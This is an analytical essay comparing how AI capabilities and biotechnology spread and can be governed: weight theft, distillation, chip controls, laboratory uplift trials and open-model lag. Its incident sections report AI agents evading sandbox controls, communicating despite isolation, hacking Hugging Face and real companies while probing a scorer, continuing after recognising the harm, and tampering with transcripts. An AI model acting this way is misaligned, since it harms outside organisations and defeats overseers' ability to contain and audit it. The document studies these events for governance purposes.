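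Nobody can count the holders of a released model. A hosting site can count downloads, but one person may download a file ten times while another passes it to a hundred people on portable drives. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring a country's stock and comparing it with the records, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A treaty that required everyone to delete a dangerous open model would therefore be impossible to verify.

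### How well companies guard their weights

A company that keeps its weights private has to stop others from taking them, and a single thief can post the file for everyone. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone put them online for anyone to download.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, introduced the usual scale for measuring this kind of security. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's security company. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. At level 3 it can hold off advanced criminal groups or disloyal employees, and at level 5 it might withstand a powerful state that has made the theft a priority.

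Companies don't publish their security levels. Lisa Thiergart, a specialist in AI security, guessed in the talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers attackers with expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. If Thiergart's guess is roughly right, the best state hackers could probably steal most leading models. But a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so not every theft would make the model available to everyone. A thief who wants attention, or who objects to secrecy on principle, is more likely to release it.

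The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If a company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, a 1.05-terabyte file would take nearly ten days to leave, and someone might notice during that time. Anthropic didn't claim that its measures would stop the most capable states.

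Weights are also easier to guard than the knowledge of how to train them, because a company can keep the weights on a small number of secured servers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that training methods are found in code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A rival who learns a method still has to pay for a training run, but the method makes that run cheaper.

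Attackers sometimes steal access to a model instead of the model itself. In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and used about $600,000 worth of a developer's models over three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). A provider can end such theft by cancelling the key.

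### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect security for the weights wouldn't protect everything in them, because a rival can distil a hosted model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done this to its Claude models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. These figures come from the accuser and don't measure how much the other companies' models improved, but they suggest that the method is cheap. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $10, 16 million answers would cost $160,000.

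Distillation is more like ordering DNA than copying a file. The copier pays for each answer, and the provider sees each question and can close the account. The copier also needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and acquires only some of the original model's abilities. But if the copier then publishes the new model, those abilities can't be recalled, as with any published model. Moonshot publishes its weights, though it is unclear whether any of Kimi K3's abilities came from Claude.

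### Living things copy themselves

Biological information can also be copied freely. Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and a file containing a viral genome is usually smaller than a phone photo. Copies are stored on computers all over the world. This information has been available for decades, much like the weights of an openly released AI model, and no government could reverse its release.

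DNA is also easy to multiply once a laboratory has some. Biologists routinely put it into bacteria, which duplicate it each time they divide. A laboratory therefore needs the supplier for a new sequence but can often make more of one it already has. A live virus or bacterium can also spread on its own after its release, whereas a weights file stays where it is until a person or a program copies it.

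"DNA has to be made" loosely describes the physical barrier between having a sequence and having a working organism. Moulange and colleagues point out that when AI tools design proteins and other biological parts, someone has to turn the design into a physical agent before it can hurt anybody. The sequence was also only a starting point for the scientists who rebuilt horsepox.

In AI, most of the cost comes before the file exists. In biology, much of it comes afterwards. Let T be the cost of training a model and c the cost of a computer to run it. Let D be the cost of the DNA for some organism and L the cost of the laboratory work. If N groups each want the capability, and the biological groups all start from a published sequence, the totals are

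AI: T + N × c

Biology: N × (D + L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is $50 million, c is $10,000, and D and L total $100,000. With a thousand groups, the AI capability costs an average of $60,000 per group. With a hundred thousand groups, it costs $10,500. The biological capability costs an average of $100,000 per group however many groups there are. If a company has already paid for the training and published the weights, each later group pays only the $10,000.

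A group that has made a pathogen can spare others the expense by giving them a living sample, from which they can grow more. This is a real weakness in the barrier that having to make DNA creates. But samples have to pass from hand to hand, many need careful storage, and the giver takes a risk with each recipient, whereas a person can post a model anonymously to the whole world in an afternoon. A pathogen's ability to copy itself makes an outbreak far worse, but it doesn't make the pathogen nearly as easy to distribute as a model.

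### Chips as AI's physical input

Chips are most like DNA synthesizers when someone wants to run a model at scale. One Apple computer is enough to get advice from a model, but running a thousand agents at once takes a great deal of hardware. Limits on chips therefore affect how much a group can do with a downloaded model more than whether it can use the model at all.

Advanced chips are in some ways a much better chokepoint than DNA. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. DNA suppliers operate in many countries, and a laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer doesn't need to order from any of them.

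| | Advanced AI chips | DNA from a supplier | Benchtop synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Very few | Many, in many countries | Several |
| What the seller learns | Who the buyer is | Who the buyer is and the exact sequence | Who the buyer is, and the sequences only if the machine reports them |
| Reuse | Any model, for years | One sequence per order | Many sequences, with fresh chemicals |
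| Visibility | Obvious in a large data centre, easy to hide in small numbers | A record of every order | A machine that fits on a bench |

Chip sellers learn less about how their products are used than DNA suppliers do, and buyers can reuse chips for new purposes. A DNA supplier gets a new order for each new sequence and can see what the sequence is. A chip seller usually deals with the customer once and doesn't find out what the chip later runs, unless someone builds controls into it or the customer rents it from a cloud provider. A chip bought for video games can be used five years later to run a model that didn't exist at the time of the sale. Benchtop DNA synthesizers have the same problem, which is one reason they worry people who rely on suppliers to check orders.

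### Is there an equivalent of enriched uranium?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no chokepoint like enriched uranium, which made controls on nuclear weapons enforceable, though enormously expensive. The core techniques of AI are well known, and other states can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest measure of a kind that countries often use to protect a technical lead. They think these controls do far less to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, since open models and hosted services put the public at most a few months behind the frontier.

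In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that chips are to AI what uranium is to nuclear weapons. Securing uranium allowed states to make rules and negotiate treaties about it, and the three expect the same to be true of AI chips, whose production is concentrated in Taiwan. They want governments to track shipments and inventories so that they reliably know where high-end chips are, and to stop smugglers from supplying the chips to terrorists and small hostile states.

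Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia chips to train its model, and a user needs four to run the 4-bit version. It seems feasible for governments to keep a group from getting the thousands of chips needed to train such a model, but not the four needed to run it once it is published. One cluster of chips can train a model that other people then run on their own chips. Uranium is different because each bomb needs its own supply, so a country that builds one doesn't reduce the amount anyone else needs.

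Kapoor and Narayanan therefore go a little too far when they say that AI has no physical bottleneck, because training frontier models has one. But they are right that this bottleneck doesn't protect a capability once someone has published it. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they also want strong protection for weights and warn about open models. Their strategy works only if governments can stop companies everywhere, including in friendly countries, from publishing dangerous weights. Kapoor and Narayanan foresee the same requirement and reject the strategy partly because they expect it to lead to licences for new models and government control over what researchers may share. The two sides disagree less about chips than about whether the strategy justifies these controls.

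Toner argues that export controls keep down the number of very large clusters. They can also limit how many copies of a model a hostile group can run, but they can't recall chips already sold, and they do almost nothing about small models. Puri notes that the United States didn't restrict exports of the older Nvidia chips that were enough for the simulated scams. Some biological tools need little more than those chips. RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, has 130 million parameters and would download in seconds. Moulange and colleagues calculate that it took eight older chips four weeks to train, at a cost of about $10,000 in 2023.

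Governments could try to control the export of the weights themselves, but published weights are hard to control this way. When Moulange and colleagues wrote in 2023, the US Commerce Department's export rules exempted most software that was freely available on the internet. The United States had earlier tried to control encryption programs, treating them as something like arms exports, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released one. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, and the government eventually gave up most of the restrictions after court rulings and changes of policy. In this respect, encryption is a closer precedent for open weights than DNA is. Weights are much larger than encryption code and take a data centre to produce, so a government has more ways to control them before a release, but afterwards its position is about as weak as it was with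 encryption.

### Which conclusions fail

People who have downloaded a copy of an AI model never have to go back to a supplier, which undermines the argument for screening AI users the way DNA orders are screened. The argument still holds for hosted models, because their users send every request to the provider.

Copying also makes it harder for governance to adapt after a capability has become cheap. If a government finds its rules on DNA synthesis too loose, it can tighten them, and the new rules will cover every later order, including orders from people who bought under the old rules. But a new rule about model weights covers only models that haven't been released yet, so regulators who want to prevent a dangerous release have to act on predictions and tests, before there is any record of harm.

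Once a model is public, no agreement on access to it can last, as pessimists argue, and copying is a stronger reason for this than falling prices. Before release, access is easier to control than it has ever been in biosecurity, because a new model starts as a file on computers that one developer controls. Many pathogens occur in nature and their genomes are already public, so governments never had a single original to guard. This advantage lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable model, which becomes easier each year as compute needs fall.

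The ease of copying AI models does not weaken the hopeful argument from defence. It may even strengthen it in computer security, because software patches can be copied too, while someone has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine.

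## Can AI do serious harm without a laboratory?

AI agents have already broken into the computers of real organisations, using only software and an internet connection. Nobody has shown that they could kill large numbers of people this way. A dangerous DNA sequence does nothing until someone turns it into a living organism, and in the best experiment so far, AI models from 2025 gave beginners little help with that work. Newer models may help more, so the laboratory barrier could be weaker than that result suggests.

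### Between a sequence and an organism

A person who has bought viral DNA still needs living cells, chemicals, specialised equipment and somewhere to work. They also need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. For example, an experienced biologist can tell by looking at a dish of cells that they are unhealthy, which a beginner may learn to notice only after losing several batches.

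Failures also compound, because each stage depends on the one before. Suppose a project has eight stages and a beginner has a 75% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all eight at the first attempt is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, and cheaper DNA barely improves it. The beginner can try again, but every repeat takes time and materials and gives other people another chance to notice.

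In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology to make bacteria produce a particular protein. The researchers concluded that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. Their pilot had at most ten participants, too few to reliably measure "uplift", their word for how much better people perform with AI than without it.

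### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

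The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured out small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measured RNA. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

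Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome, whether participants completed the three central tasks of growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's slightly lower rate could easily be due to chance.

The result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The cell-growing task was more informative because most people managed it. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.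 Across the work as a whole, completion was higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in that chance to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a comparison planned in advance.

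Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real project would be. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they never had to use the product of one task in the next. Other features probably made AI look less useful than it could be. Participants had eight weeks, only four hours of training in how to use the models, and no access to the models outside the sessions. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

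The same kind of help makes a large difference on biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of these tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was one of the models that beginners used in that trial.

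### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Some of the trial's results don't fit the obvious explanation for this gap, which is tacit knowledge. Growing cells should depend heavily on tacit knowledge, since it takes sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, far more than Hong and colleagues expected. Many more people failed at assembling DNA, which depends partly on choosing the right fragments and chemicals. Someone can write down how to choose them, but the models often got this wrong. People with AI asked for their materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to ask for the wrong ones.

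*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, but that accuracy has risen since. A model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

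How long the laboratory barrier will last depends partly on why beginners failed. If they failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better models won't help them much. If they failed partly because of bad advice, part of the barrier has already gone. Rodriguez and colleagues make the second possibility more plausible, but a beginner still has to carry out good advice, and an improvement on paper may again turn out smaller in the laboratory. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so the uplift from current models is unknown.

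Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that governments shouldn't rely on inexperience at all. Drawing on SecureBio scientists' combined 60 years or so in laboratories, they say the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. They are right that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because universities teach basic laboratory skills to large numbers of students every year, and a trial of novices can't show how much AI would help those people. But "myth" seems too strong when about 94% of the trial's participants failed to complete the central tasks in a laboratory that someone else had paid for and stocked.

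Even a large uplift wouldn't raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they expected that most people newly able to do the work wouldn't want to start an outbreak. Their estimate is an informed guess, and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many participants in the original trial would complete the central tasks, predicting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group.

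### What agents have done through computers

A cyberattack has no equivalent of bench work because it consists of commands run on a network. An AI agent that can run those commands doesn't need a person to carry them out.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

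AISI soon repeated the test with a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower involves industrial systems, and no model had completed it before.

A success rate of 3 in 10 is less of an obstacle here than in a laboratory, where a beginner may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. Anyone with enough computing power can run ten copies of an agent at once. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

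On a real network, the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a failed attack may alert the people defending it. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The tests show that the model can take over a small, weakly protected system.

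In July 2026, AI agents attacked real systems during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. The test covered several models, mainly an unreleased one, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

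The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had worked out a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

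Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for another way to pass. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking for information about how the automated scorer worked more than for the answers, although early press reports, including one by Fortune (2026), described the attack as a search for the answers. The finer details are uncertain because the investigators had to rely on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts.

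OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

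| Model | Effect on real systems | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then got into a security company's infrastructure | Considered that the internet might be real, decided that it was simulated, and continued |
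| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, which is mildly encouraging, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, which is discouraging.

All these incidents happened in tests in which the developers had told the models to hack something and had turned off protections that customers' models have. OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, and Anthropic says that its own would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are vouching for their own products, but it would still be wrong to assume that an ordinary office agent is about as likely to attack someone as the models in these tests. With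 an open-weight model, however, the person who runs it decides whether it has any guardrails.

### How far a digital attack can reach

The damage in these cases was stolen credentials, exposed data and compromised machines. That is serious for the organisations affected, but a mass-casualty attack has to act through something physical, such as a hospital, a power grid, a chemical plant or a pathogen.

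The Cooling Tower result brings AI a step closer to such systems, but it came from a simulation without defenders. An attacker who takes over the computers at an industrial site may still be unable to make the site kill people, because engineers often fit safety devices that work independently of the control computers, and staff can shut down some equipment by hand. An attack on hospitals or the electricity supply could kill people by delaying treatment. That danger would mostly pass once engineers restored the service, whereas a contagious virus can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped acting.

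So biological attacks are much harder to carry out than cyberattacks and could be much worse. DNA has been fairly cheap for years without leading to an engineered pandemic, but this is weak evidence that cheap AI will be equally harmless. The difficulty of laboratory work is probably part of the reason for that record, and it does nothing to slow down a cyberattack. Defenders against cyberattacks have to rely on other protections, such as patching their software.

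Anyone who argues that cheap AI will lead to millions of deaths has to explain which physical system the harm would pass through and why the obstacles there would fail. If the answer is an engineered virus, the laboratory barrier still applies.

### Is the laboratory barrier getting weaker?

If AI could also run the laboratory, much of this difference would disappear. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have connected a model to an automated laboratory, which tested 36,000 different reaction mixtures, more than any beginner could test by hand. But the laboratory still needed people, and testing mixtures is a much narrower job than rebuilding a virus.

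*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a similar division of labour. Agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, and an expert who uses them can try out far more designs than before. In the early examples, people still do the physical work, though GovAI thinks it may become possible to automate this too. Companies are already working to connect agents to machines. Anthropic, for example, is giving a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers a preview of a shared standard for agents that operate physical devices.

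Automation wouldn't necessarily make biology harder to police. Someone who sends experiments to a commercial automated laboratory no longer needs laboratory skills, but does need the company to accept the job. A few large operators might be easier to supervise than thousands of laboratories. That advantage would last only while the machines were too expensive for most people to own. A service can turn into a product that laboratories buy for themselves, as happened with benchtop synthesizers.

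AI is further along in designing organisms than in making them. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published work in which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, the developer of Evo 2, used AI to write complete genomes for viruses. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that they chose viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. They trained their models on large collections of DNA, and then on a small virus called phi X174 and thousands of its relatives. They made and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

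Some of the 16 reproduced faster than natural phi X174. One contained a protein from a more distant relative, a swap that human engineers had tried without success. So the models were doing more than copying existing genomes. AI-designed sequences may also be harder for DNA suppliers to recognise as dangerous, since they needn't closely match any sequence on a screening list.

This work does not provide a recipe for human viruses. The genome of phi X174 has only about 5,400 letters, and the new viruses are close relatives of natural ones. More importantly, 269 of the 285 designs failed, and the researchers had to make and test every one to find that out. A skilled team can do this quickly and safely with a virus that infects bacteria, but a person designing a virus to spread among humans would have no comparably simple test of whether it did. AI could give experts new designs to make, but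 it doesn't give beginners the ability to make them.

Lack of knowledge seems to be the fastest-weakening obstacle to turning a genetic sequence into an organism, because models now give better advice and better designs. The need for materials, equipment and practical skill is weakening more slowly. A government that relies on the difficulty of laboratory work to limit biological misuse probably still has some time, but it can't work out how much from a trial of 2025 models.

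### Harm that no user intended

Biosecurity checks on people are meant to identify anyone who wants to do harm. They would not have helped in July 2026, because the people running the agents were OpenAI and Anthropic employees carrying out authorised safety tests. They would have passed any check on their identity or motives.

The agents didn't set out to hurt Hugging Face either; the harm was a by-product of trying to complete a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic says it saw no evidence in its six runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

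Laboratory accidents are biology's precedent for harm that nobody wanted. Safety rules deal with them through containment, such as sealed rooms, protective clothing and procedures for handling samples. These rules work whatever anyone's motives, and they carry over to AI better than customer checks do. Anthropic's case looks very much like a laboratory accident, because someone left open a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic now says that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in.

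OpenAI's case fits less well. A virus can escape through a torn glove, but it doesn't look for one. OpenAI's agents searched for ways around their restrictions and shared what they found. Containment for agents therefore has to withstand something that probes it for weaknesses, which is closer to guarding a prisoner than storing a sample. And the attack wasn't an accident in the ordinary sense, since METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment and unethical, and joined in anyway. According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers want.)

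This changes the argument from falling prices as well as the argument for screening. Toby Ord worried about a growing pool of people who might misuse a technology. With agents, the number of incidents could grow even if the number of malicious people stayed the same, because it also depends on how many agents are running. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43. Agents doing ordinary work under ordinary safeguards should have a far lower rate than agents in a hacking test, but nobody knows how much lower, and cheap models will be run a great many times.

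Agents leave detailed records, and in that respect they are easier to govern than pathogens. Anthropic discovered its incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and METR could read the reasoning that agents wrote down before they joined the attack. Outbreak investigators have no comparable record. The transcripts aren't perfectly reliable, since METR found that agents had tampered with about 7% of those it examined, though only in small tests. They are also of little use if nobody reads them in time. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and it didn't find them until late July.

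## Does AI capability spread faster than biotechnology did?

An ability that only the best AI model has today will probably be available within four to eight months in a model anyone can download. Some biotechnology has spread almost as quickly among trained scientists, but it took years to reach amateurs, who could do much less with it. Organisations adopt both technologies slowly, which tends to help attackers, who don't need institutional approval for their plans.

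### What people mean by "spread"

People who disagree about how fast a technology spreads are often talking about different things. One is access, or who can obtain the capability, for example by downloading a model or ordering a gene. Another is skilled use, or who can get good results from it. A third is adoption, or how much companies, hospitals and governments use it in their ordinary work.

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 online from 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. But Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips, so most people who could download it couldn't run it. A hospital that had the chips would still need to find a use for the model, check it against privacy rules and train its staff.

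People who say AI spreads in months can be right, as can those who say it will take decades, because the first group usually means access and the second usually means adoption. An attack requires access and skilled use by a few people, while defending a country requires thousands of organisations to adopt AI.

### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI measures access by how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models of any kind. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points on the index. In an update covering January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months and 8 points.

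For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled data and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That test favors open models. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap enough that the two could count as level. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

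The true lag may be longer still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, the same lag that CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

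Epoch also warns that AI companies don't always release their best models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the real lag between the frontier and the public is three months longer than the measured lag. But a power company can't use those months to prepare unless someone tells it what the model can do.

### The lag in hacking ability

An average over many subjects is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. It uses 70 short tests of particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5,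 which was almost seven months older. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few network simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task on track. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests, so they can't show how far open models lag in virology.

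The tests can't predict the next lag in hacking either. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. Comparing release dates measures how long open developers took to match the last closed model they caught up with. If they took a year to match Mythos Preview, nobody could have predicted that from the four-month figure.

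How Kimi K3 compared with American models depended on the test. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a general comparison of chatbots, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an assumed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. It did beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

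A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. This makes it hard to claim that the lag is steadily disappearing, but it doesn't prove that the lag has grown since the summer, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

### When a frontier ability reaches a home computer

A government or a large company could run a model that needs 64 data-centre chips, but the same ability takes longer to reach hardware that an individual might own. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of its analysis kept by Longterm Wiki. Epoch adds that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate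 is over a year old and can't show when a gaming chip will run a model that matches Mythos Preview.

An attacker doesn't need to own any chips, however, because many companies rent out access to open models. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attempt to attack one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model got less far, but anyone could afford to run it many times. The public therefore doesn't have to wait for an ability to reach a gaming chip before using it. That delay matters mainly to people who want to hide what they are doing from every provider.

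### How fast biotechnology spread

Biologists have no benchmark score for making the same calculation about laboratory techniques, so the comparison has to rely on individual cases, the most obvious being CRISPR gene editing. In June 2012 Doudna, Charpentier and their colleagues showed in test-tube experiments that they could direct Cas9 to cut DNA at a chosen place. By January 2013 other teams had used it to edit human cells.

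That took about six months, roughly as long as open AI models take to catch up with closed ones. But those teams already had human cells, equipment and people who had used older editing tools, and some had started work on CRISPR before the 2012 paper appeared. CRISPR was also easier to use. The older tools required a newly engineered protein for each place the teams wanted to cut, while CRISPR needed only a new guide molecule.

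Amateurs got CRISPR later than professional scientists did, and could do less with it. In late 2015, more than three years after CRISPR was first demonstrated in a test tube, the biologist Josiah Zayner began raising money online for home CRISPR kits. The kits let people edit harmless bacteria. That is far easier than growing human cells, which almost half of the unaided beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial failed to do. Medical use took even longer, with British regulators approving the first CRISPR treatment in November 2023, more than eleven years after the test-tube demonstration.

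The ability to build viruses seems to have spread more slowly than gene editing. Scientists in New York made a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Fifteen years later, a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, whose genome is almost thirty times longer. The horsepox project was more ambitious, so the gap doesn't reliably show how long the skill took to spread. But the people who rebuilt horsepox were still specialists, even though the polio paper had been available to anyone since 2002.

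Equipment can eventually replace some of the skill a technique requires. In the mid-1980s, biologists who copied DNA using PCR moved tubes by hand between hot and cooler water baths, and added fresh enzyme after each heating because the heat destroyed it. Within a few years, a heat-resistant enzyme and a machine that changed the temperature automatically made both chores unnecessary. PCR then took much less patience, but each laboratory still had to buy a machine and learn to use it.

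AI developers can make a model easier to use without anyone buying new hardware. If a hosted model needs carefully worded instructions and its next version doesn't, every user benefits on the day the provider switches over. Skilled use can therefore spread almost as fast as access when the whole task is done on a computer. This is less true of tasks that include laboratory work, because updating the model doesn't improve the user's manual skills or equipment.

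Three famous techniques are too few to show how fast biotechnology usually spreads, and they probably became famous partly because they spread well. Still, they suggest that AI capability spreads only slightly faster than biotechnology did among experts, but much faster among everyone else. That raises more concern about misuse than the reverse would, because there are far more people outside laboratories than in them.

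### Slow organisations and quick attackers

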